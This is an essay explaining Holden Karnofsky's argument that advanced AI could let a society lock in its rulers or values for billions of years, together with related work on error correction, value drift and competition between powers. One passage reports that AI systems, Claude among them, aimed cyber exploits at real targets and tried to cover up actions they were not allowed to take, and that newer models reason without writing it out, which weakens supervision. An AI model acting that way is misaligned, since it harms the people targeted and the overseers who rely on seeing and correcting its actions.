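# Holden Karnofsky on lock-in and the far future

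## What Karnofsky wrote and what he means by lock-in

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could let a society fix its rulers or its values in place for billions of years. If he is right, events this century could determine what life is like across the galaxy for almost all of the future.

Karnofsky made the argument on his blog, Cold Takes, mainly in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, which he posted on 11 November 2021. The title refers to his “most important century” series of posts, which he had started that July. He thought lock-in was one of the two weakest parts of the series.

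Karnofsky came to the subject from philanthropy. In *The “most important century” blog post series*, his summary of the argument, he says he has spent most of his career on the question of how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for evidence-backed charities in global health and development, and then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker more willing to take risks, which he was jointly running when he wrote the series. The Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky* ranks Open Philanthropy among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015.

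Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology he was writing about. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined in January 2025 as a member of its technical staff, and that he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He works mainly on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 3.0 to 24 February 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argued for that version, which dropped many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead where doing so would be dangerous.

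### The three texts

Karnofsky first described lock-in at any length in the closing part of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (27 July 2021). Digital people are hypothetical conscious people who exist as software. Whoever ran the software could copy them, run them at different speeds and reset them to an earlier state. In the short section on lock-in, Karnofsky observes that regimes, ideologies and cultures have always come and gone, then describes how the leader of a government of digital people could rig their virtual surroundings to keep both the leader and the leader's favourite ideology in power permanently. He also gives a benign version, in which a fair and prosperous civilization uses the same means to prevent any dictator from ever taking over.

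A post on the blog Overcoming Bias criticised the idea later that month, and a brief exchange followed in the comments. By November Karnofsky was calling his July section "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to back it, only some informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel had made while working at Open Philanthropy. He tries to do somewhat better in the November essay, where he asks why past emperors and dictators, many of whom would have liked to keep things as they were forever, all failed, and whether technology would remove the causes of their failure. He ends by conceding that lock-in remains "one of the more under-developed parts of the series" and that he is far from confident in his thinking about it.

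*Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* (5 August 2021) is a four-minute post about why Karnofsky thinks on such long timescales, and it contains no argument for lock-in. He had argued a few days earlier that economic growth at today's rate cannot last another 10,000 years, and some readers had more or less replied that the question could wait a few thousand years. His answer is partly ethical. He thinks that things matter more when they affect more people, and he expects vastly more people to live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations. He also points out that nearly all economic growth and technological progress has happened within a few hundred years, a tiny part of the history of life, and he suspects that people who have only lived in that period overrate how stable it is.

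In the August post, Karnofsky considers an objection that lock-in would answer. The objection is that nothing anyone does today can affect all the people of the next several billion years, so it is better to focus on the generations within reach. Karnofsky replies that he isn't convinced, and gives reducing the risk of existential catastrophe as an example of something that can have such an effect. Lock-in would be another example. If a society can fix its values for good, then whoever shapes those values at the start affects everyone who comes after. Karnofsky only hints at this when he asks what kind of digital civilization people will create for the long run.

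In the collected edition, *The Most Important Century*, the July essay is part of the main sequence, and the November and August posts are appendices. A reader who goes straight through first finds a few paragraphs that illustrate lock-in, then reaches the defence of the idea about 120 pages later.

### The series in outline

The series starts from a kind of AI that Karnofsky calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is his main example of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. In the collected edition he puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Once PASTA exists, he expects scientific and economic progress to become explosive, and humans as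 we know them to lose control of the world fairly quickly. The world might then be run by digital people, by misaligned AI (AI whose own objectives are incompatible with human ones), or by something else very unlike us. Whatever runs it could spread through the galaxy and, if lock-in is possible, stay much the same for billions of years.

Karnofsky uses "explosive" to describe growth that accelerates through a feedback loop. He thinks that for most of economic history, more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. His summary of the series gives a toy example that starts with eight units of food and eight ideas, each of which raises food output by half. Together the ideas multiply output by 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 25.6, so eight units become 205. Those feed 205 people, who have 205 ideas, and the next round of growth is far larger. The loop broke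 a couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI systems that have ideas, and that can multiply as fast as anyone can build computers for them, would restore the loop.

Karnofsky considers this step the more serious of the two weak points in the series. If AI could do 99% of what scientific progress requires but could not run certain experiments or get them past a regulator, the last 1% might hold up everything else. In the collected edition, he accepts that his conclusions need an extreme degree of automation. He replies that it need not cover the whole economy, because AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes might be enough. He admits that he has not shown in detail how even this would work.

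By late 2026 the leading AI companies were openly trying to automate AI research, which is one part of PASTA. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, the former Anthropic safety researcher Joe Benton (2026) describes them as racing to build AI that can improve itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of Anthropic's October share-sale filing, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, as the company's core business plan.

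### Lock-in and dynamism

Karnofsky uses "lock-in" to mean that key things about a society, such as who is in power or which religions or ideologies dominate, are "locked into place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years". The opposite is dynamism, or instability, where such things change over decades, centuries or millennia.

The definition covers only key features. A society could invent new music, settle new planets and argue about most things, and still count as locked in if the same ruler or creed remained dominant throughout. In his July example, the head of government makes only certain things unchangeable, starting with who is in charge.

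Karnofsky's definition of lock-in also sets a very high bar for duration. An empire that lasted three thousand years and then fell would count as dynamism, because its rulers changed on a scale of millennia. Human civilization is roughly 10,000 years old, and a billion years is 100,000 times that. Lock-in therefore requires more than a long run of luck or good management. The ordinary causes of change must have stopped operating, or something must reliably undo their effects. For the same reason, he does not base his case on institutions that have happened to last. A regime that lasted a million years and then collapsed would not fit his definition of either lock-in or dynamism well, but little in his argument depends on such cases.

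Lock-in is also different from human extinction, though the two can overlap. If humanity died out and left nothing intelligent behind, there would be no society whose features could become permanent. But extinction and lock-in could both happen if misaligned AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy in pursuit of its own objectives. Lock-in can also happen without killing anyone. In the scenario Karnofsky discusses most, a permanent dictatorship rules over digital people, and the scenario is frightening in good part because they never age or die.

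Karnofsky calls lock-in "a scary possibility by default" but allows that some kinds could be good, such as permanent protection of human rights. In July he had gone a little further and imagined a civilization that becomes fair, prosperous and committed to self-determination, and then stays that way for a very long time. He worried there about hasty lock-in, in which people fix a society in place before they have the wisdom to know what is worth preserving. He does not discuss a problem with even the good kind, which is that a society that can never revise its idea of human rights cannot correct its mistakes about them.

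### Two senses of "most important century"

Karnofsky uses the name of the series in two senses, which he explains in a short appendix to the collected edition. Lock-in matters to only one of them.

In what might be called the transition sense, this is the most important century for humanity because it is the last in which humans can shape how the world passes to something else. For example, the first digital people could copy themselves and work so fast that ordinary humans would soon lose track, so the choice of who they are and what conditions they live under might matter permanently. The most important century in this sense can differ between species. Karnofsky says the most important century for chimpanzees may have been one in which humans began to emerge, and that whatever comes after us may have its own.

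In the more ambitious galaxy sense, this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because it will produce civilizations with locked-in values that fill the galaxy for billions of years. No later century could matter as much, since the main questions would already be settled. Karnofsky loosens this a little in the November essay. He argues that if lock-in is a serious possibility, a century that prevented it and kept the future open would also have done the most important thing any century could do. The galaxy sense still depends on lock-in being a real threat, even if it never happens.

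If something like PASTA arrives this century, he gives the transition sense at least a 50% chance of being true and the galaxy sense at least 25%. Multiplied by his two-in-three forecast for transformative AI by 2100, those come to about one in three and one in six. He does not derive either figure and says he does not mean to be precise. The galaxy figure is half the transition figure, which suggests that he thought lock-in about as likely as not once humans were no longer the main force in world events.

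Someone who doesn't believe lock-in could happen can therefore reject it and still accept much of Karnofsky's argument. He does this himself at the start of the November essay, where he assumes that nothing ever becomes permanent and that billions of unpredictable years lie ahead, and concludes that the transition sense still holds in full. He also says he cares less about whether the title of the series proves true than about whether he is pointing at something that people badly underrate. He kept lock-in in the series because he thought it was a real possibility that would raise the stakes of the century further.

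## How technology could make a society permanent

Karnofsky does not lay his argument out in numbered steps, but it needs five premises:

1. Many rulers have wanted to keep their society as it was forever, and all of them have failed.
2. They failed for identifiable reasons.
3. Advanced technology could remove those reasons.
4. At least one society with that technology will choose permanence.
5. Once a society has chosen permanence, it lasts.

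The history is the least controversial part of Karnofsky's argument. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and Karnofsky thinks that some elected governments would also have fixed parts of their society permanently if they could have. He lists five causes of change that technology might remove, and a sixth, attack by other societies, that he thinks it might not. It is harder to know whether this list is complete, and any cause he overlooked would still change society after technology had dealt with the rest.

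*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman first posted in October 2022, treats the same question at much greater length. The report is not wholly independent of Karnofsky. According to the forum version, *AGI and lock in*, parts of it began as an unfinished report that Riedel prepared at Open Philanthropy, where Finnveden, the lead author, was also working by the time the finished report came out.

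Their list of past causes includes two that Karnofsky does not list separately. New technologies can favour new values, as when farming made societies more hierarchical or the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. A state's own supporters can also turn on it, for example when an army launches a coup. The authors expect technology to stop changing values once every major technology exists, and coups to stop once loyal AI has replaced the soldiers and officials. They don't present their list as complete either.

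### The causes technology might remove

Karnofsky begins with ageing and death. Every powerful person eventually dies, so over a long enough period power changes hands many times, and a lot changes each time. Digital people need not age or die, and he thinks science could probably make the same true of biological humans. It is unclear how much difference this would make, partly because an immortal ruler could still change their mind. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would hold power for only four more years.

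Populations change too, mostly because one generation replaces another. Karnofsky expects a highly productive society to fill any given area quickly. If nobody then dies, there is no room for newcomers, and the same people stay indefinitely, though they can still persuade one another. Until the area was full, its population could change faster than any human one, since whoever controlled the copying of digital people could add as many supporters as the computers would hold.

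Karnofsky uses "chaos" to mean that no government can see or control most of what goes on in its territory. Technology has already extended governments' reach, and whoever runs the server of a virtual environment could monitor and control everything in it. Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost of similar monitoring. They think that in 2022, about $10 an hour rented computing power that probably matched a human brain. At that price, a human-level AI could watch one person around the clock for about $88,000 a year, and they expect computing to get much cheaper. Karnofsky also suggests that rulers could police a society with copies of themselves. This seems more doubtful, because copies of a human brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness.

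Natural events such as climate shifts and shortages have disrupted many societies, and Karnofsky thinks that technology could make such disruption extremely rare. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, a society would need a failure rate from all causes of about one in 100 million per century. *AGI and Lock-in* uses Toby Ord's estimate that the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse is about one in 10,000 this century. At that rate, a civilization would have an even chance of lasting 700,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a billion.

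Technology would therefore have to cut the natural risk about ten-thousandfold. Finnveden and colleagues point out that asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes become global disasters mainly by filling the sky with dust, which would have little effect on machines that ran on nuclear power or stored energy. To last billions of years, a civilization would also have to leave Earth before the sun made it uninhabitable.

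The last cause on Karnofsky's list is the search for improvement. Most governments today don't want permanence, because they see their job as making people's lives better. Karnofsky expects improvement to slow eventually, so more governments might prefer to keep what they have. This is the weakest of the five. A society can run out of easy improvements while its people still disagree about whether its current state is good, and that disagreement gives them a reason to keep change possible.

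### A society that resets itself

In Karnofsky's most vivid example, from the July essay on Cold Takes, nearly all of these causes disappear at once. A community of digital people forms its own government, either by overpowering the old one or with its consent. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals basic human rights. Its head then reprograms the virtual environment in which everyone lives, or uses robots to alter the server, so that certain things, such as who is in power, can never change. If one of them is about to change, the software blocks the action or returns the environment to an earlier state.

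Suppose some officials plot a coup and the software resets everything to the previous month. The reset erases their memory of the plot but restores whatever grievances led to it, so they may well plot again. If the software is deterministic and nothing new comes in from outside, they will plot in exactly the same way, and the society will repeat the same month for as long as the server runs. That society would count as locked in, but few dictators would want this outcome. Resetting only the key features, which Karnofsky also mentions, avoids the loop but leaves the plotters with their memories and a reason to try something else.

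The method works better for some features of a society than others. Software can easily check who holds an office, but checking whether an ideology still dominates is much harder, because citizens might keep reciting a creed long after they had come to mean something different by it.

Someone could also destroy or hack the server from outside. Karnofsky replies that after a long period of space settlement, the server might be light-years from anyone who would want to do so. But it would still need repairs, and the machines that replaced its worn-out parts would work outside the environment that resets. They would have to keep following the regime's instructions for as long as the regime lasted.

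### Keeping a record intact for a billion years

Karnofsky thinks that if enough of society is digital, technology could suppress these causes well enough to keep society stable for billions of years. His reason is that digital error correction can keep several copies of information and use them to detect and undo any change. He relies on Jess Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021), which he says argue that error correction could achieve "quite extreme levels of stability".

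Keeping just a few copies of a record can make it much less likely that the correct version is lost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each copy has a 0.001 probability of being corrupted between one check and the next, and that each check restores the version most copies share. With three copies, the correct version loses its majority only if at least two are corrupted in the same interval, which happens about 3 times in a million. With five copies, at least three must be corrupted in the same interval, which happens about once in 100 million.

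A 90% chance of lasting a billion years requires that same failure rate of one in 100 million per century, so five copies would be just enough if the checks came once a century. If the same 0.001 chance applied to every day, five copies would fail thousands of times in a billion years, and the record would need nine copies to have a better than 90% chance of lasting that long.

Finnveden worked through more realistic figures in a comment on the report. He started from a reported error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At that rate, a single bit has only a 0.4% chance of staying correct for a billion years. With three copies of each bit and a daily majority vote, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still probably pick up about a million errors. With five copies, the petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Finnveden would keep five copies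 at each of five separate sites, in case of earthquakes or accidental deletions, for a total of 25 times the original storage. A working civilization would still have to supply electricity and replace old hardware.

These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages everything in it at once, so Finnveden wants the copies kept at separate sites. But separate sites don't protect against a fault that all the copies share, such as a bug in the software that counts the votes. If a shared fault had even a one-in-a-million chance per century of ruining every copy, the chance of the data lasting a billion years would be about 1 in 22,000, however many copies there were. Deliberate tampering can be even worse, because if someone altered three copies out of five in the same way, the next check would overwrite the two good ones.

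### From stored values to faithful institutions

Even a perfectly preserved record has no effect unless someone or something applies it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could do this. They claim that AGI would make it possible to store complex values far into the future without losing any information. With enough investment, they add, people could build AGI-run institutions that pursued those values competently and faithfully until something external stopped them or the values themselves implied that they should stop. Their argument that such an institution could withstand external threats assumes that it is dominant, meaning that it has uncontested military and economic power.

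Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving whole minds as well as documents. The Bible has survived, but nobody can ask its writers what they think of a new technology. A preserved mind could be an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed edge cases at length with an institution's founders. Later generations could ask it to rule on a case the founders never imagined.

An institution can have such values carried out faithfully only if it can give AI systems the goals it intends. The authors accept that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but they think lock-in needs only an easier version of the task. The AI would not have to be more capable than a human, its values would only have to be close enough to the founders', and a dominant institution could take its time while keeping rival systems out of use.

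Even if the AI starts out with the right goals, it may not keep them. Error correction guards against accidental changes to data, but a system that learns can also change while working correctly. This is one source of value drift, a gradual change in what a person, AI system or institution aims at. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, learning new facts might not change them. But human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if an AI's values are too, new experience could shift its goals. New knowledge can also change what the concepts in a goal mean. For example, an AI told to protect democracy would have to decide what that meant in a society where voters could copy themselves.

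Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies. For example, an institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, so that the AI had no time to drift. But the copy would have to learn about a world that might have changed enormously, and whoever briefed it could influence its decision. Constant resets would also make it hard for the AI to do any job that depends on experience. The researchers add that treating AI systems this way could be seriously wrong if the systems were conscious.

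Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders and then vote. This deals with random drift, but if every copy has the same flaw in its reasoning, a bad argument that exploits the flaw will persuade them all.

The most drastic remedy is to limit what anyone may think about. An institution could stop philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress so that its AI never faced an unfamiliar situation. A society that halted technological progress too early might never be able to leave Earth. It would also need a way to recognize dangerous ideas before they spread. When a commenter asked how such a filter could work, Finnveden answered "By being unreasonably conservative", though he said this seemed like a bad idea. Most AIs would be confined to narrow jobs, and none would be allowed to deal with anything that looked like ethics.

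The authors are more confident about storage than about drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but admit they can't identify and rule out every source. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could last by stagnating completely.

Current methods are far from what such an institution would need. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the company's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing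 out its reasoning. This makes AI harder to supervise by reading what it writes, though his team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

How well alignment training carries over to new situations seems to depend on the method. Anthropic found that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test improved its behaviour on the test but not on separate audits, whereas training on documents about the model's principles and stories about admirable AIs had a broader effect. Finnveden and colleagues ask what a well-funded institution could eventually achieve, so these findings don't refute them, but they do suggest that the first governments that want to make their societies permanent may not know how.

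*AGI and Lock-in* also argues that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. It allows that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they could never revise. It also allows that all institutions that kept reflecting on ethics might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could lock in whatever values they liked.

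### Ever more chances

Karnofsky accepts that a government able to lock in its society might choose not to. He replies that a society opposed to lock-in gets "ever more chances" to change its mind, while a few years under a government that favours it could lock the society in indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a society with a fixed probability each year of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one.

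How well this works depends on how the risk changes over time and whether lock-in ever ends. The following results use invented rates.

| Chance of locking in | Chance of reopening | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per century | None | 63% have locked in after 100 centuries |
| 1% per century | 1% per century | Half are locked in over the long run |
| 1% per century | 0.1% per century | 91% are locked in over the long run |
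| 1% in the first century, then half as much each century | None | The total never passes about 2% |

Karnofsky's conclusion follows if the risk of lock-in stays roughly constant and locked societies almost never reopen. But if value drift or shared faults reopen locked societies about as often as open ones lock in, lock-in stops becoming more likely over time. The risk could also fall if an open society gets better at defending itself. Karnofsky also imagines a future that deliberately protects diversity and some randomness. Finnveden and colleagues would reply that if lock-in became permanently very unlikely, the society must already have stabilized something. That is fair, but a society with a permanent safeguard against dictatorship could still change in far more ways than a permanent dictatorship could.

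Karnofsky adds that digital people could experience a lot of subjective time by the end of this century. If they ran a thousand times faster than humans, they would experience 1,000 centuries in one calendar century, and a 1% risk of lock-in per experienced century would make it almost certain. But the risk may not rise in proportion to their speed if it depends partly on physical tasks such as building servers or travelling between stars.

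A society could also become permanent gradually. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a government might at first want only enough stability to last a few decades. If AI made wars and changes of power happen much faster, human leaders might need unusually stable institutions just to live out their natural lifespans. Once those institutions existed, making them last far longer might take little extra effort.

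### Slower change without a decision

Values might also settle without anyone aiming to make them permanent. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study one way AI could contribute to this by simulating 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. A second point represents the values that would serve the person best in current conditions, and it drifts or occasionally jumps. People move towards it as they learn from experience, while also following their neighbours and exploring a little at random. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user back towards that average.

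The authors call the strength of this pull "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that the usage isn't standard. It measures how much influence the assistant has over its user. When the best values drift at a constant speed, their equations for one person and one assistant put the user behind by

(*a* + *u*) / (*u* × *w*) × the speed of drift,

where *a* is the assistant's pull, *u* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user learns from experience. With the default settings (*a* = 0.1, *u* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the user is 40 steps' worth of drift behind. Without the assistant's pull, the figure would be 20.

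Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, any increase in the pull leaves people worse off. They also simulate a sudden, large shift in the best values. People whose assistants pull weakly recover quickly, while those whose assistants have a pull of 0.5 are still badly adapted when the 150-step run ends. They propose an assistant that relaxes its pull and updates faster when its user falls behind. A real assistant could not measure this lag directly and would need a proxy.

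The paper calls the result value lock-in, but it is a delay, which is much weaker than what Karnofsky means. Under steady drift, people's values still change at full speed, only later. After a single jump, everyone in the model eventually reaches the new best values if those stay put. At a pull of 0.5 and otherwise default settings, the remaining gap shrinks by nearly two-thirds about every 130 steps. In a version where social conditions respond to people's values, strong assistants slow change across the whole society but never stop it.

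The authors also assume that the drift is always in a good direction. They acknowledge that if conditions started to favour, say, weaker human rights, attachment to old values could protect against this.

Nobody in the simulation is born or dies, so Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a reasonable approximation only within a generation. Karnofsky's digital people might have no generational turnover either, so in that respect the model suits his scenario better than it suits ordinary human societies. But the model would produce a permanent society only if someone stopped people from learning from experience altogether, or kept resetting them before they had learned much.

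## Whether competition between societies would prevent lock-in

A government that controlled everything inside its borders could still lose a war, or have to remake its society to avoid losing one. Karnofsky considers this threat the one source of change that technology seems unlikely to remove. Governments of digital people could still attack each other, and would negotiate knowing that an attack was possible.

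Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, had published a critique of Karnofsky's July essay that emphasized this point. According to the brief summary in Karnofsky's November essay, the critique argued that the population in such a world would grow until nearly everyone had to spend nearly their whole existence working to survive.

### Why competition could mean constant work

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it costs $1 an hour to run a digital person, and an hour of their work earns $10. They can cover a full day's running costs with less than two and a half hours of work. But at those wages, anyone with a spare computer can profit by running another copy, and the copies compete for the same jobs. Once this competition has lowered wages to $1.05 an hour, each copy has to work almost 23 hours a day to cover the same costs.

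A government could prevent this by limiting copying. But a rival that set no limit would have more workers, and could use their output to build a stronger army. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

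Assadi gives two reasons why this sort of pressure could return, even though most people today live well above subsistence. First, if a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person can't grow forever, while population can keep growing until it uses up the surplus. Second, technology now changes too fast for competition to eliminate less effective institutions before conditions change again. If technological progress stopped, competition would have time to eliminate them, and the practices that won might stay dominant indefinitely, even while rulers kept losing power to one another.

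Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a world of hard-working digital minds, or "ems", and people disagree about how bad that world would be. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asks why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, uncomplaining workaholics with almost no personal life. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the book, Hanson argues that many of the people we most admire today are workaholics, and he doubts that thoughtless workers would be the most productive. Neither point affects whether competition would prevent a government from keeping its society unchanged.

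*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if AI systems were equally good at practical tasks whatever their ultimate goals, values would have much less tendency to outcompete one another. A religious state and a secular one could run equally productive factories and equally good armies, so neither would have to give up its beliefs to keep up. But this applies only to values that take few resources to uphold. A state that spent half its resources on cathedrals would still fall behind one that spent them on expansion.

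Karnofsky gives three reasons why military competition might end altogether.

### One power gets far ahead

Whoever develops PASTA first, even by a few months, might soon have the equivalent of a several-century lead in science and technology. That could allow one power to take control of Earth. Karnofsky thinks this might end the threat of attack for good, since there is no sign of intelligent life elsewhere.

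The size of the lead depends on how fast technology advances. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and say this may well be an understatement. At ten times the normal pace, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of ordinary progress. For it to be worth three centuries, the pace would have to reach 1,200 times normal while the runner-up was still three months behind. Accelerating growth could produce a lead that large, but only if rivals could not steal or copy the leader's work in the meantime.

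The leader would also have to turn better technology into control over countries with nuclear weapons. Assadi points out that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar jump could take a country from 15% today to something like 95%. Even then, a coalition with the other 5% might have a lot of leverage if it had nuclear weapons. North Korea has much more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence, with an economy about a twentieth the size. A power that alone had a reliable defence against nuclear missiles could overcome this obstacle. Several countries could also speed up at about the same time, so that none got far ahead.

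To prevent a decisive lead, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping access to the most advanced AI open to many parties. If this worked, it would make a permanent global dictatorship less likely but also leave more powers competing.

The third main claim of *AGI and Lock-in* concerns the case where one power becomes dominant or the major powers merge. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the report argues, the institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions. It would need to start with uncontested dominance and have a goal of keeping that dominance, if only as a means to something else. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It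 might not have to watch people very closely, as long as it could stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle empty parts of space.

Finnveden and his co-authors allow for a few exceptions. The institution might meet an alien civilization that is already stronger, and usable resources will eventually run out. A physical event that disrupted the whole universe would also end the institution, though they know of none that standard cosmology predicts.

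This claim answers the Overcoming Bias critique only if an institution first becomes dominant. Dominance also becomes harder to sustain as the institution spreads. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a distant colony that stopped following its instructions could arm itself for tens of thousands of years before the news reached the capital. The institution would have to prevent value drift in every colony, because any colony that drifted could become a rival.

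Hanson has a different worry, that power without rivals may decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he observes that empires seem to rise and fall consistently, and asks whether global governance will decay in the same way. But in *What Makes Stuff Rot?* (2021), he suggests that global structures that repress dissent could last a very long time even while they rot, since they face little outside competition. Assadi quotes a similar argument by Caplan, that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Decay would make change possible again only if it also weakened whatever kept rivals down.

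### The powers divide the galaxy

The major powers might foresee this danger and agree to divide the galaxy, with each promising never to enter another's territory. Karnofsky says such promises might be enforceable, depending on how technology develops.

Enforcement is difficult because an agreement can change the balance of power it was based on. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree the first has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could split the disputed resources 60–40 and avoid fighting, but the first country would then be stronger than before, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. Courts solve this problem within a country by enforcing contracts, but no court can do this for sovereign states.

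Rivals might solve this by jointly building "treaty bots" that would enforce the agreement autonomously, but each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden something in the design. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The software was meant to check that an object was a warhead before a country got credit for dismantling it, and entrants had to rig it without making it look suspicious. The winning program would accept an object that contained very little nuclear material.

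Assadi is not convinced that advanced AI systems could prove they would keep their promises by showing each other their code. If they resemble today's machine learning systems, they may learn little more from their code about how they will behave than we learn about ourselves from our brains. He also thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour transparency over deception.

Distance would also make the treaty harder to enforce. If one party broke it on the far side of the galaxy, the other might not find out for tens of thousands of years, so settlers would have to take the means of enforcement with them, and it would have to keep working when nobody at home could check it.

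There may also be little time to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI research takes off. A likely reason is that a power that already knows it is winning has less to gain from sharing. They calculate that at ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could speed up the bargaining, though human leaders might still insist on making decisions themselves.

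### Settlements that are easier to defend than to attack

If settlements in space are much easier to defend than to attack, each could ignore its neighbours, and no treaty would be necessary. Assadi compares such settlements to the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life while farmers took over most of the good land on the continents. Their isolation protected them only until outsiders had ships that could reach them. To last billions of years, a settlement would have to be safe from every weapon anyone might later invent, so military technology would probably have to stop improving first.

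In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, permanently protecting societies in different groups from each other. But settlements in the same galaxy won't have this protection, and they matter most for Karnofsky's argument.

A strong defence also protects only those who have already claimed territory. While empty space remained, the fastest settlers would get most of it, and they might be people who cared about little except spreading. Assadi describes a way round this, in which groups with other values compete as hard as anyone at first and live by those values once they are safe. They would need to postpone acting on those values for a very long time without losing them.

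### The chance that competition decides

Assadi also thinks that three things could stop competition from determining the future, and they closely match Karnofsky's replies: a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If competition is bound to decide the outcome when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

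If each of the three conditions has an even chance of being missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. Lowering that minimum below 1% requires about 80% confidence that each condition holds, even supposing that the earlier ones are missing. These figures are illustrative, since Assadi gives no estimate of his own, and they assume that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first.

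The true probability could be well above the minimum. A world government could let competition continue, or could last a million years and then break up, which would still leave most of the future to its successors. But a large advantage for either attack or defence could help end competition. If attack is much easier, a small lead may be enough for one power to conquer the rest, though weapons that strongly favoured attack might also destroy everyone. Societies can keep others from interfering with them if defence is much easier. Competition seems most likely to last when neither has a large advantage.

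### Three kinds of future

Karnofsky sorts possible long-run futures into three broad kinds. In "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition can fix whatever features of its society it likes, and does. In "predictable competitive dynamics", military rivalry continues and the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings end up with most of the galaxy. Who rules may keep changing, so this need not count as lock-in by his definition, but someone could still predict the general character of life billions of years ahead. In "true dynamism", the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have taken deliberate steps to prevent the other two.

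He then supposes that all three possibilities are equally likely as seen from today. There would then be a two-in-three chance that the broad shape of civilization across the galaxy becomes predictable, through either lock-in or competition, and a one-in-three chance that it stays open, with billions of years of important and surprising events to follow. Karnofsky concludes that if this century decides which of the three happens, it could be the most important century in every case, since even the events of an open future would depend on this century having kept it open.

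This thesis excludes some possibilities, although it can look as if no outcome could refute it. It would be false if competition would win whatever anyone did, or if some later century could reverse the result, because this century would then not determine the outcome. Competition may be easier to reverse than lock-in. European states, for example, fought one another for centuries, and most of them now belong to the European Union.

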